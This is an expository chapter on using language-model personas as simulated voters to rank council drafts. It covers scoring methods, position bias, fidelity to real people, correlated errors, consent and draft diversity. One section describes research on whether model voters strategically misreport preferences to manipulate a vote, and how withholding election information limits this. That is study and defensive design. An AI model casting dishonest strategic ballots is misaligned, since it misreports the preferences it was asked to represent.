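A language model can also judge a draft without writing anything. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, give a model a person's written opinion, ask for a paraphrase and put the candidate where the paraphrase would go. The voter's score is the average log probability of the candidate's M tokens, a₁ to a_M:

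s = (1/M) Σ ln p(a_k | opinion, a₁, …, a_{k−1})

Dividing by M prevents long drafts from losing simply because they are long. If the tokens of a 300-token draft have a typical probability of 0.5, and those of a 200-token draft 0.45, the log-probability totals are −208 and −160, so the shorter draft scores higher. Dividing by length gives averages of −0.69 and −0.80, which puts the longer draft ahead.

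Blair and Larson tested this score on data that Fish and colleagues had collected from 42 people. Each person had written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements from 1 to 5. Blair and Larson computed the scores with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, then calculated the Spearman correlation between each person's ratings and the scores. This correlation is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. They repeated the test with only the last quarter, half or three quarters of each opinion. The correlation rose as the model received more of the opinion, but they describe it as still somewhat low when the model had the full text.

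This is weak support for using likelihood as a vote, because each person's correlation is based on five ratings and all the ratings concern one topic. The shortened versions also kept the end of each opinion, so part of the improvement may come from restoring an opening sentence that stated the person's position.

A second experiment tested whether a profile changes the probabilities of the words it is relevant to. The researchers compared pairs of sentences that differed in a word or two, such as eating spaghetti versus eating pancakes, with and without a profile stating that it was morning. The profile's effect on the probabilities changed most at the word that differed. They found the same pattern in a handful of short examples with two models, so information in a prompt does affect the probabilities of the relevant words, at least when the link is this obvious.

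This voter needs a written opinion and a model that provides the probabilities of text it did not write. Its score can fall both when a draft contradicts the opinion and when the draft adds something the opinion doesn't mention. If the café owner wrote only about deliveries, a draft that also provides parking for disabled drivers becomes less probable as a paraphrase, even if the owner would welcome the parking. Bland, predictable prose tends to score well because its tokens are probable after almost any opinion. The council could reduce this advantage by subtracting the score the draft gets with the opinion left blank. Blair and Larson used that difference in the word-swapping experiment but did not compare it with people's ratings.

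### Asking for scores or rankings

Reward models and likelihoods give a number for every draft, and the council can turn those numbers into a ranking or a set of pairwise choices. A prompted model has to produce its ballot in a particular format from the start. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 to approve any number of projects, choose exactly five, divide ten points between projects, or rank a top five, and found that the format influenced the outcome of the models' votes. With unlimited approvals, students and the two models differed in how many projects they chose, so a simulated voter's approval may not mean the same thing as a person's.

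Scoring has the advantage that the model can consider one draft at a time. But 16 drafts cannot all receive different whole-number scores from 0 to 10, so some must tie. Chooi and colleagues consider breaking ties at random or telling the model not to repeat a score. Random tie-breaking adds a preference the voter never expressed, which is harmless if the tied drafts are nearly identical but not if they tied only because the scale was too coarse. Telling the model not to repeat a score turns the scores into a ranking.

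Asking for a full ranking in a single reply takes the fewest model calls, but it failed badly in the experiments, which used 100 statements. Even the most capable models tested often returned nearly the same order for very different personas, typically the order in which the statements were listed, or the reverse. Comparing statements two at a time makes each decision easy, but this method was rejected because it takes too many model calls.

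The format they adopted asks for a ranking in stages:

1. The model sees all 100 statements, each labelled with a four-letter code, and lists its ten favourites and its ten least favourite in order.
2. The program removes those 20 and shows the model the remaining 80, from which it again picks a top ten and a bottom ten.
3. After four rounds 20 statements are left, and the model ranks them all.
4. The program joins the pieces into one ranking. If a reply contains a code that doesn't exist or repeats one, the program asks again, up to 20 times.

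They compared this with scoring, using GPT-5 mini and 100 personas, at three settings for how much the model reasons before answering. The last column gives the correlation between the ballots and the order in which the statements appeared. A value near 1 or −1 means the model mostly followed the list, forward or in reverse.

| Format | Reasoning | Different rankings out of 100 | Correlation with list order |
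|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten and bottom ten | minimal | 79 | 0.029 |
| Top ten and bottom ten | low | 98 | 0.043 |
| Top ten and bottom ten | medium | 100 | 0.033 |
| Scores | minimal | 99 | −0.126 |
| Scores | low | 100 | −0.987 |
| Scores | medium | 98 | −0.952 |

With low reasoning, scoring produced 100 different rankings, nearly all of which roughly reversed the list. Checking only whether the voters disagreed would not have caught this. More reasoning made the scores worse, so raising the reasoning setting is not a safe fix.

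Staged ranking passed both checks, but random ballots would pass them too. Rankings made with low reasoning correlated at 0.80 with those made with medium reasoning, which is better evidence that the rankings have some content. But the correlation is below 1, so the reasoning setting, which is unconnected with the person, changes part of the ballot. At minimal reasoning, 807 of the 1,307 replies were invalid, compared with 67 of 567 at low reasoning. Invalid replies add to the cost, and simply discarding them would be unfair because any type of persona that caused more errors would lose votes.

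For 16 drafts, the council could use a smaller version, taking a top four and a bottom four and then ranking the other eight. Chooi and colleagues did not test slates of this size, and 16 drafts may be few enough to rank all at once. The council can check this by giving the same voters the drafts in two different orders and comparing the rankings.

A similar problem arises when a new statement has to be placed in a finished ranking. The researchers tried asking for its position directly, splitting the ranking into chunks, comparing the statement with every other one, and repeating the whole staged ranking. They tested each method by removing statements from known positions and checking where it put them back. Repeating the staged ranking came closest, but that method had also produced the original positions, so the test mainly shows that it gives consistent results.

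### When pairwise choices go in circles

A voter who compares drafts in pairs can prefer draft 7 to 11, 11 to 14, and 14 to 7. No ranking fits all three preferences. A prompted model can produce such a cycle because it judges each pair separately. Comparing a reward model's scores directly avoids cycles, because numbers always have an order.

Bradley–Terry noise can easily produce cycles. The café owner's scores for drafts 7, 11 and 14 were 1.5, 1.3 and 1.2. If the owner's three pairwise choices are drawn independently using those scores, the chance of a cycle in either direction is about 25 per cent, almost the same as if each choice were a coin toss. With 16 drafts there are 560 groups of three, so a voter who finds many drafts nearly equal will produce many cycles without holding any strange views.

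Sorting programs hide cycles in a voter's preferences. To save comparisons, they assume that a voter who prefers 7 to 11 and 11 to 14 also prefers 7 to 14, so they never make the comparison that would reveal a cycle. The resulting ranking looks consistent but depends on which pairs the program happened to compare. Chooi and colleagues describe an even shorter procedure for a rule that needs only each voter's least favourite candidate. It compares two candidates, keeps the less liked one, compares that with the next, and continues through the list, which takes 15 comparisons for 16 candidates. If the voter's least liked candidates form a cycle, the starting order can determine which one the procedure returns. When the budget allows, it is more robust to ask about all 120 pairs and rank candidates by their number of wins. The number of cycles then measures how reliable the voter is.

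### Reducing the effect of list order

Yang and colleagues also found that the order of the projects influenced the votes of GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. Those models date from 2023, but GPT-5 mini's scoring results suggest that newer models still have the problem.

Position bias does more damage when every voter sees the drafts in the same order. Suppose that six of the 30 simulated residents pick whichever draft comes first. If draft 1 always comes first, it gains six votes regardless of its quality, which could easily decide a contest among 16 drafts. If the program shuffles the list separately for each voter, those six votes are spread at random and each draft gains 0.375 of a vote on average, though the six ballots are still uninformative. For pairwise comparisons, the program can ask each question twice with the drafts swapped and record a tie if the answer changes. A model may also respond to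 the number 1 as well as to the first position, which is a good reason to label the drafts with random codes.

Yang and colleagues found a trade-off, as temperature varied, between the diversity of the simulated votes and how well they matched the students' own. Raising the temperature to make simulated voters less alike is therefore a poor substitute for information about the residents.

### Strategic voting and how to ask for sincere ballots

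A voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their ranking. Suppose the council uses the Borda count on drafts 3, 7, 11 and 14, where first place is worth three points. One voter ranks them 11, 7, 14, 3 and another ranks them 11, 7, 3, 14. The café owner's true ranking is 7, 11, 14, 3. If the owner reports it, draft 11 beats draft 7 by eight points to seven. If the owner instead reports 7, 14, 3, 11, draft 7 beats draft 11 by seven points to six.

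By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a voter can sometimes gain by lying under any rule that involves no chance, lets any of at least three candidates win and doesn't let one voter dictate the result. Such lies are harder to find under some rules than under others.

It is largely unknown whether language models look for chances to gain by misreporting their preferences. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark to measure this. It gives a model a true ranking, everyone else's ballots and the voting rule, in 600 small elections under five rules. A program tries every ballot the model could cast to check whether a profitable lie exists and which ballots achieve the best outcome. The scoring separates successful manipulation from failed attempts, and from lies in elections where no lie could help. Four versions of the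 prompt, labelled sincere, strategic, civic and expert, test how much the wording matters. The paper reports reference values calculated by the program but no results for language models.

The closest evidence it cites comes from Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. The networks learned to exploit the Borda count more easily than instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest candidate round by round. Their success does not show what a language model would do when playing a café owner, because the networks were trained to manipulate.

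The council can avoid most of the risk by withholding the information a strategic voter needs. In the example, the owner could gain only by knowing the rule and roughly how the others had voted. A prompt for a sincere ballot should therefore include the description of the resident, the request and the shuffled drafts, and leave out the rule, the other voters and any indication of which draft is likely to win. It should ask how this resident would rank the drafts on their content, not which draft would be fairest to the city, because a model answering the second question would already be making the compromise that the voting rule is supposed to produce. Chooi and colleagues also tell the model that its ranking should reflect the persona's values and must not copy the order of the list.

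To check for strategic voting, the council can name a voting rule in the prompt and change the named rule between runs while keeping the ballot format the same. A sincere voter's ranking should change no more than it does between two runs with identical wording.

Personalised reward models and likelihood scores pass this test automatically, since neither uses information about the election. But residents who know their answers will train a simulated voter could still exaggerate their preferences, for instance by always choosing against the draft that seems most likely to beat their favourite. The reward model would then reproduce the exaggeration in every later vote.

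## Whether simulated voters judge as real people do

The bounds on the size of the electorate assumed that every simulated resident judges exactly as the real one would. In practice, a simulated voter's judgement can differ from that of the person it stands for, a difference called the fidelity gap. The harm from this gap depends largely on whether the voters' errors cancel out or skew the vote in the same direction.

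### Individuals, groups and winners

Suppose that only drafts 7 and 14 remain, and that 18 of the 30 real residents prefer draft 7. The simulation correctly predicts the votes of ten of those 18, and of four of the 12 who prefer draft 14. It therefore gets 14 of the 30 votes right, slightly fewer than a coin toss would on average. But draft 7 still wins by 18 to 12, as it would among the real residents, because the eight errors in each direction cancel out.

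Now suppose the real voters prefer draft 7 to draft 14 by 16 votes to 14. If the simulation is wrong about two of the people who prefer draft 7, it gets 93 per cent of the ballots right but elects draft 14.

A correct total can also hide errors about groups. If the eight residents wrongly moved to draft 14 were all shopkeepers, and the eight wrongly moved to draft 7 were all bus passengers, the simulation's total would be correct but its results for both groups would be wrong.

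So we need to check separately whether the simulation predicts how individuals vote, whether it reproduces the spread of opinion in a group, and whether it elects the same winner as real voters would. The 18-to-12 simulation would be good enough for a council that only wants the winning draft, but not for one that wants to look up how the café owner voted. A voting rule that protects minorities requires the simulation to get the spread of opinion within groups right.

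### Predicting one person

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,784 Americans with simulated versions of themselves. The participants had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and background. The researchers put each person's answers into a GPT-4.1 prompt to create a "digital twin", then asked people and their twins the same questions in 19 new preregistered studies. The studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article.

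They measured accuracy as one minus the average distance between a person's answer and their simulated twin's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between human and simulated answers across people for each outcome.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
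|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers did not significantly improve accuracy over the 14 demographic facts, but they raised the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen using an example of two demographically similar people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from the full data might answer 3 and 5. All four predictions are one point off, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

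For a vote, the correlation matters more. If it were zero, a model's score for a draft would be unrelated to who the voter was, and the council would be counting 30 noisy copies of one model's opinion. A correlation of 0.2 means that the twins account for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The correlations were lower still on political outcomes and on questions that asked for a positive or negative evaluation, and a vote on the high street involves both.

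Peng and colleagues cite an earlier study whose results looked better. In it, Park and colleagues built simulated people from two-hour interviews and reported a relative accuracy of 85 per cent on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Relative accuracy is the model's accuracy divided by people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers on a second occasion. Park and colleagues also reported a much higher correlation, but they calculated it across the questions each person answered. A model can do well on that measure by predicting answers that are popular with nearly everyone. That ability would also help it rank drafts for the café owner, but a single reward model already has it, and the case for consulting an electorate depends on telling voters apart.

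Changing the model didn't help much. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 trained further on the participants' earlier answers. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with the temperature set to zero. Models released in 2026 may do better, but this comparison gives no reason to expect that greater capability alone will make simulated votes match real people's more closely.

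Simulated voters match real ones much more often in two-party elections than in votes with many options. In *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) measured how often human and simulated ballots agreed on head-to-head choices between options. Agreement averaged 84.5 per cent for US presidential elections. For participatory budgeting in the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents chose among many local projects, it was 5.7 per cent for the actual vote and 28 per cent for a survey version. Ideology predicts much of a voter's choice between a Democrat and a Republican, but less of a choice between a playground and a tree-planting scheme. A slate of 16 drafts is probably closer to the Aarau ballot.

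### Too alike within groups and too far apart between them

The digital twins varied less than the people they imitated on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers were closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own, which suggests that the base model's opinions made the twins more alike. They were closer still to the answers of twins built from demographics alone. The model mostly gave a stereotyped answer for people of the same age, income and party, even when the 500 answers should have distinguished a person from that group.

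The twins were less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes, and for people with strong political views. A council that uses simulation to include residents who rarely answer consultations may therefore get its least reliable ballots for some of the people it most wants to hear from.

Stereotyping also pushes groups apart. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B vote as respondents to the American National Election Studies, a survey in which people report how they voted. They used every respondent with a two-party vote and a complete profile, between 1,978 and 5,141 people per election. The profile gave race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics. Both models got about 85 per cent of individual votes right in 2020. Claude's error in the overall Democratic share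 was at most 3.1 percentage points across the three elections, but its errors for large groups were several times that size.

| Claude's Democratic share minus the reported share, in points | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −8.5 | −9.4 | −10.6 |
| Women | +3.3 | +8.6 | +3.5 |
| High-school education or less | −4.7 | −7.6 | −10.8 |

Men vote Republican more often than women do, but the simulated gap was about three times the real one. When the prompt gave only a voter's gender, Claude assigned every man to one candidate and every woman to the other in all 20 repetitions. Giving the full profile reduced this stereotyping but did not eliminate it.

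Errors about racial groups were less regular. For 2020, both models overestimated the Democratic share of the Native American vote by more than 13 points, but were within one point for Black voters and five for Hispanic voters. The size of the Native American error is uncertain because the sample had only 89 Native American respondents. Still, an audit that covered only Black and Hispanic voters, the two minorities researchers examine most often, would have missed it.

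Personas of people who don't exist bring a further problem, because a model has to make up the details. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used six open models to produce about a million personas, starting from basic census facts such as age, sex, race and state. The models then added income and occupation, then political and leisure preferences, and in a separate version wrote a free description. In simulated US elections, the personas with only the basic census facts came closest to the real results. The vote moved further left as the models wrote more, until the Democrats won every state in a simulation of 2024. The same drift appeared for 2016 and 2020, even though the models had presumably seen those results in training.

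The drift also appeared outside elections. As the descriptions grew longer, simulated people increasingly preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper, less green one. Li and colleagues had no human answers to that question, so the shift alone doesn't show which personas were right. Still, it should worry a council that is about to ask simulated residents whether to close a street to cars. A hobby and a life story make a persona look more like an individual, but if a model invented the story, the added detail may only increase the influence of the model's own preferences on the vote.

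Personas built from real data can also predict poorly when the data concern something other than the survey's subject. Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, derived personas from film reviews, shopping histories and answers to other surveys, then predicted how demographic groups had answered five target surveys. On three of the five, a prompt that gave only the country or a single demographic fact came closest to the human distribution. On the General Social Survey, when the prompt gave one demographic fact, 15.1 per cent of the simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 16.9 per cent with personas from film reviews. Much of the problem came from guessing reviewers' demographics wrongly and so using their personas for the wrong groups.

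Nearly all of this evidence is American. Von der Heyde and colleagues, cited by both Qi and colleagues and the Czech study described below, found that the accuracy of predicted votes in the 2024 European Parliament elections varied widely between countries and languages. The American figures may therefore not apply when a council in a small country simulates residents in a language that makes up little of the training data.

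### Right winners for uncertain reasons

Results were more encouraging in the Czech Republic. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026) described 3,880 survey respondents to four OpenAI models, in Czech, using ten facts about each, such as age, district, income and interest in politics. For each respondent, the models gave a probability of voting and a probability for each party. The researchers added these up, so one simulated person could contribute fractions of a vote to several parties. The best models' estimates of the parties' shares in the 2021 election were off by about 2.5 percentage points on average, roughly the same as late opinion polls.

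Neruda and colleagues also asked the models directly for the election result. GPT-4.1 was off by only 0.5 points, so it had evidently learned the outcome in training. The respondents' profiles clearly affected the predictions, and the simulation reproduced which parties draw on similar voters. But the test can't separate inferences about Czech voters from memorized facts about the election. Neruda and colleagues call elections an easy case because so much has been written about who votes for whom. A vote on 16 newly written drafts has no published result that a model could have memorized.

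Testing on an election held after the model's release avoids this problem. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *FlockVote* for the 2024 US presidential election, using an April 2024 version of Alibaba's Qwen-Max. For each of seven swing states, they created 1,000 synthetic voters from census data and gave them summaries of the candidates' policies. The simulation predicted the winner correctly in six states and missed Nevada by a margin of 0.17 per cent. Trump won all seven, so guessing Trump everywhere would have been more accurate. Because the voters were synthetic, their individual votes could not be checked against those of real people.

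The choice of profile fields could also change the winner. In a separate run on the 2020 election, the simulation picked the wrong winner in Wisconsin until Zhou and colleagues added education to the profiles. In Georgia, the same addition lowered the simulated Republican share from 45.4 to 41.9 per cent, further from the real share of 49.9 per cent.

Majumdar and colleagues found that simulated voters matched real ones much better on winners than on ballots. In Aarau, the two groups' winning projects agreed about 70 per cent of the time under two rules designed for proportional representation. The rules explain part of this agreement. One of them, the method of equal shares, funds many cheap projects that need little support, and it kept 84 per cent of the same winners even when 80 per cent of the voters didn't vote. The advantage over the usual rule, which funds the most popular projects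 first, shrank when the researchers compared equal numbers of winners. The council needs a single draft for the high street, so it won't have a long list of winners in which individual errors matter less.

### How many independent voters 30 simulated ones are worth

A large electorate averages out individual mistakes only to the extent that those mistakes are independent. Simulated voters that run on the same base model have a common source of mistakes.

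Let each voter's score for a draft contain an error with variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two voters. The error in the average of V scores then has variance

(σ² / V) × (1 + (V − 1)r)

With n independent voters the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

n = V / (1 + (V − 1)r)

For V = 30 and r = 0.2, n is 30 / 6.8, or about 4.4. As V grows, n approaches 1/r, so an electorate with r = 0.2 can never be equivalent to more than five independent voters.

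| Correlation of errors, r | 30 voters | 300 voters | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 300 | none |
| 0.05 | 12.2 | 18.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Disagreement between simulated voters does not show that their errors are independent. The real café owner, wheelchair user and student gave draft 3 scores of 2, 1 and 9. If the base model is biased toward pedestrian streets and adds a point each time, the simulated scores are 3, 2 and 10. These scores differ from each other as much as the real ones do, but each is one point too high, and averaging any number of them does not remove the error.

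The formula covers only simulation errors. Thirty voters still represent 30 people, so adding more reduces the risk of drawing an unusual sample. But with r = 0.2, the 423 voters that the worst-case bound required for 16 drafts would reduce simulation errors only as much as 4.95 independent voters would.

Measurements of r come from panels of models acting as judges. Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*). The majority label from 100 people served as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Majority voting was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single model. Independent judges with the same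 individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong on about one item in 11.

In *SynthAVE* (2026), where models judge product labels for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a smaller reduction, with ten judges comparing pairs of answers equivalent to 3.51 independent votes.

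None of these judges was playing a resident. Different personas might make the errors of simulated residents less alike, while a shared base model might make them more alike, so r = 0.2 is an illustration, not an estimate for the high street. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that an average r may not be enough anyway. Claude's simulated men were too Republican and its simulated women too Democratic, so the errors partly cancelled in the total but accumulated within each group. A simulated electorate could therefore have a low average r and still badly misrepresent permit holders.

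The council would need real ballots to estimate r. It could ask ten of the 30 residents to score the drafts for several past requests, subtract their scores from the simulated ones to get the errors, and correlate the errors across drafts for each pair of residents. Repeating the calculation within groups would show in which groups the errors add up rather than cancel.

### What reduces the errors

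Running the same simulated voter several times removes random variation, but there may be little to remove. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of Qi and colleagues' respondents, and using five runs left the largest group errors essentially unchanged for both models. Instructing Claude not to under-represent the preferences of a voter's racial or ethnic community raised its largest racial error in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points.

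Spreading the electorate over several base models helps a little. *SynthAVE* found that judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If those correlations held for simulated voters, 30 voters from one family would be worth 1.8 independent voters, and 30 split evenly across five families would be worth 2.5. The benefit does not always appear. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not eliminate shared errors. Li and colleagues found the drift to the left regardless of which of their models wrote the personas or cast the votes.

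Better ways of combining the judges' votes don't help much either. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy, and also tried a standard statistical method for combining unreliable labels. Even with access to the right answers, these methods closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Removing a misleading label from voter profiles can reduce error more than adding instructions. When Qi and colleagues removed gender from the 2020 profiles, the largest error for a gender group fell by 42 per cent for Claude and 22 per cent for Llama. Removing education cut Claude's largest education-group error by 64 per cent but made no significant difference to Llama's. Removing race, however, raised the average error across racial groups by about 40 per cent for both models. Overall accuracy hardly changed in any of these cases. It seems impossible to know in advance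 which label will increase a given model's error, so the council would have to test different versions of its profiles against real votes.

Information about the voter helps most when it concerns the matter being decided. In the Aarau simulations, removing people's project preferences from the prompts hurt the results more than removing any other type of information. Lee and colleagues got their best and most stable results when they built personas from respondents' answers to other questions in the same survey, and small groups gained the most. By contrast, the 500 answers behind each digital twin said a lot about the person but had little to do with the questions that followed. Asking the café owner five questions about deliveries and parking may help more than a long personality test.

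The council can also calibrate the simulated scores with human ones. Suppose ten real residents rate the drafts, and their simulated versions rate draft 3 one point higher than they do on average. Subtracting a point from all 30 simulated scores for draft 3 would remove much of the error they share. Ten people give only a rough estimate of the correction, and it may not suit the drafts written for the next request.

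Peng and colleagues compared the twins with a conventional statistical model trained on real people's answers to the same question. With the full personal data, the model needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation, and on average only about 75 to match their accuracy. Even with 650 people its correlation stayed below 0.29, so the data may lack much of what distinguishes one person's answer from another's. Far fewer people are needed to match the twins on averages. The twins' mean answer missed the human mean by 0.35 standard deviations on average, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from asking about ten people. If a council can get ten randomly chosen residents to read 16 drafts, it may learn as much about each draft's average appeal as it would from any number of simulated residents.

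### A forecast is not consent

Better models and data might reduce all of these errors, but another objection would remain even if every simulated ballot were correct. When a model predicts that the café owner would choose draft 7, the council learns something about the owner, but the owner hasn't done anything. Voting is an act by which people take part in a decision and give it some authority. A correct prediction doesn't give the decision that authority, just as a bank that correctly predicts that a customer would lend her brother money still has no right to transfer it. People can also refuse to vote, or change their minds after talking to a neighbour.

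One reply is that the simulated vote is only advisory. Councillors still decide whether to adopt the winning draft, and they answer to real voters, so the count has the same standing as an opinion poll. This seems right as long as the councillors actually decide and the council describes the result honestly. The reply fails if the assistant publishes the winner automatically, or if the council defends the closure by saying that residents voted for it.

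Another reply is to get residents' permission. They could each appoint a simulated voter, much as a shareholder appoints a proxy, then inspect its ballots, correct them and withdraw whenever they like. Majumdar and colleagues ask who should choose the data behind such representatives, and whether citizens will keep control of them. But permission given once is weaker than a vote on the actual drafts, and few people would check a ballot for every request an assistant handles. A persona of a typical wheelchair user doesn't represent a particular person, so no one could give permission for it.

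Defenders can also point out that without simulated voters, people's views would often go unheard. Nobody polls a city's residents before every answer its assistant gives, and many people skip consultations on issues they care about. Majumdar and colleagues simulated Aarau residents who seemed likely to abstain because of low political engagement, weak digital skills or distrust of institutions. When these residents' real votes were missing, simulated votes restored some of the projects that would otherwise have lost. The recovery was greater than when the same method simulated randomly chosen absentees. The researchers do not advocate replacing human voters. They want simulated representation to bring people back to voting, so that it is no longer needed.

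This argument has less force when the council could ask people directly. It also doesn't cover people who abstain on purpose, whom Majumdar and colleagues exclude from their proposal. A resident who boycotts the consultation because she thinks the council has no right to close the street has already expressed a view. A simulated ballot cast in her name would override that view, even if it ranked the drafts accurately.

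## Sampling candidates that give the voters a real choice

Simulated voters can rank only the drafts they are given, even if they predict people's judgements perfectly. If all 16 drafts close the high street for at least part of the week, then before anyone votes, the council has already ruled out keeping it open all week. Social choice theorists use the term "agenda control" for this influence over which options reach a vote. Here, whoever chooses the language model and writes its prompt has most of that control.

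Blair and Larson argue that when a model writes first and people vote afterwards, as in the Habermas Machine and similar systems, nobody can see which trade-offs the model made or which parts of people's opinions it emphasised. Their alternative involves the voters at every token. Freedman sees an advantage in leaving the vote until afterwards, since a model that only proposes candidates can't pick the winner on its own. But the model can still rule out an option by leaving it off the slate, so her safeguard depends on the quality of the slate.

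### Filling the slate

The simplest method is to send the same prompt 16 times, but this tends to miss positions to which the model gives a low probability. Raising the temperature helps somewhat. Sampling at temperature T replaces each token's probability p with p^(1/T), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a draft's position depends on one early word, and the model gives "close" a probability of 0.85, "trial" 0.12 and "keep" 0.03. At T = 1, 61 per cent of slates of 16 contain no draft that proposes keeping the street open. At T = 1.5, the probability of "keep" rises to about 0.08, and the share of slates without such a draft falls to 27 per cent. But the higher temperature also flattens the probabilities of street names, dates and costs, so the drafts will probably contain more mistakes.

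The council can instead ask for particular kinds of answer. For each of her test questions, Freedman gave ten profiles to Claude Opus 5. Each profile was a list of six numbers from −2 to +2 for how strongly the answer should oppose or uphold each of her six moral concerns. She told the model not to name the concerns, so the reasoning had to convey them. Another copy of the model rated the answers blind, and its ratings correlated at 0.94 with the targets. The method therefore produced the intended variety, at least as judged by the same model.

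A profile fixes an answer's values but not its conclusion. Freedman also wrote a short label for each profile but did not show it to the model. Her label for one profile on women's rights was "civil but not political rights", but the model wrote a case for giving women the vote. That answer won more often than any other with her 20th-century jury under all four voting rules. On witchcraft, she meant one profile as a case for church penance instead of state punishment, but the model's answer told the magistrate to root witches out. So a council that varies its drafts by "room on foot" and "vehicle access" should also specify the positions it wants to see, such as a trial, a full closure or no change. Six dimensions with five levels each allow 15,625 profiles, so ten answers can cover only a few of them. A concern outside the six dimensions may not appear at all.

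Chooi and colleagues used the electorate to set the range of candidates. They gave GPT-5 mini one persona at a time and asked for a statement from that person's viewpoint, producing 100 statements from 100 personas. This method brings in positions that a neutral prompt would rarely produce, but it also carries over the personas' weaknesses, including their stereotypes. If the council writes its 16 drafts for 16 residents drawn at random, 52 per cent of slates will have no draft written for a disabled permit holder, since permit holders are only 4 per cent of the city. Reserving a draft for each named group prevents this.

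A slate of drafts written from personal viewpoints may also lack compromises. The café owner's draft protects the morning delivery and the wheelchair user's protects parking, but neither persona has a reason to protect both. Chooi and colleagues also tried a "deliberation round", in which the model wrote each persona's statement after reading the other 99 personas' statements. They left this round out of their main experiments because the simpler version gave a more interesting spread of statements. A council looking for one text that many groups can accept has more reason to include it.

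The last option is to use several prompts or several models. Using several prompts helps most when each one specifies a different position, because rewording a neutral request may not change the model's usual answer. Different models tend to answer differently, but they may all miss the same things.

### How alike repeated answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) drew attention to this problem by testing more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models often gave very similar answers, sometimes sharing long passages word for word.

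*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) measures how similar answers are for 23 models in 13 languages. It represents the meaning of each answer as a list of numbers and compares the lists by their cosine, where 1 is a perfect match. Answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.857 when they came from the same model, 0.750 when they came from different models, and 0.657 when they came from humans. Sampling from different models instead of one therefore closes about half of the gap in similarity between one model's answers and human answers.

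It is disputed how much of this should worry the council. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that *Artificial Hivemind* judged similarity against answers to unrelated prompts, and any two answers to the same question will look alike by that standard. Some similarity remained after they corrected for this, but they do not claim to settle whether the hivemind is real. The objection applies less to the multilingual comparison, because its human answers came from the same prompts. But a similarity score reflects tone and vocabulary as well as position. Two drafts that differ only in whether vans may enter before ten would score as near-duplicates, although that difference could decide the café owner's vote. The council should therefore count the different positions in its slate as well as measure how similar the drafts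 are.

Much of the loss of variety happens in post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked this loss across 13 versions of Olmo 3, a model family with published weights and training data. In the versions that reason at length before answering, the larger drop came when the model learned from example answers. In the ordinary assistants, more of the drop came from training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The same training method had different effects depending on the data, so the council can't predict how varied a model's answers will be from the method alone. The loss is in the weights rather than the reasoning format, so switching off the written reasoning probably won't bring the variety back.

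Prompting can recover some of the missing diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably raised measured diversity, contrary to the conclusion in *Artificial Hivemind* that the remedy has to come from training. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a similar result for people's values. It argues that ordinary candidate answers are too alike to reveal how people's preferences differ, and it proposes negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. A simple prompt-based version significantly improved the coverage of diverse values. To collect preferences, the researchers showed people three answers produced this way and one default answer from a Llama model. The council could copy this design with 12 deliberately varied drafts and four default ones, so that voters could still choose an ordinary answer.

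Greater variety doesn't help if the drafts are bad. To find out whether a method lowers quality, the council can mix the method's drafts with default ones, hide which is which, and ask people to rate them for accuracy and clarity. It should compare the best draft for each position as well as the average ratings, since a few weak drafts do little harm if the voters can reject them.

### Checking the slate before the vote

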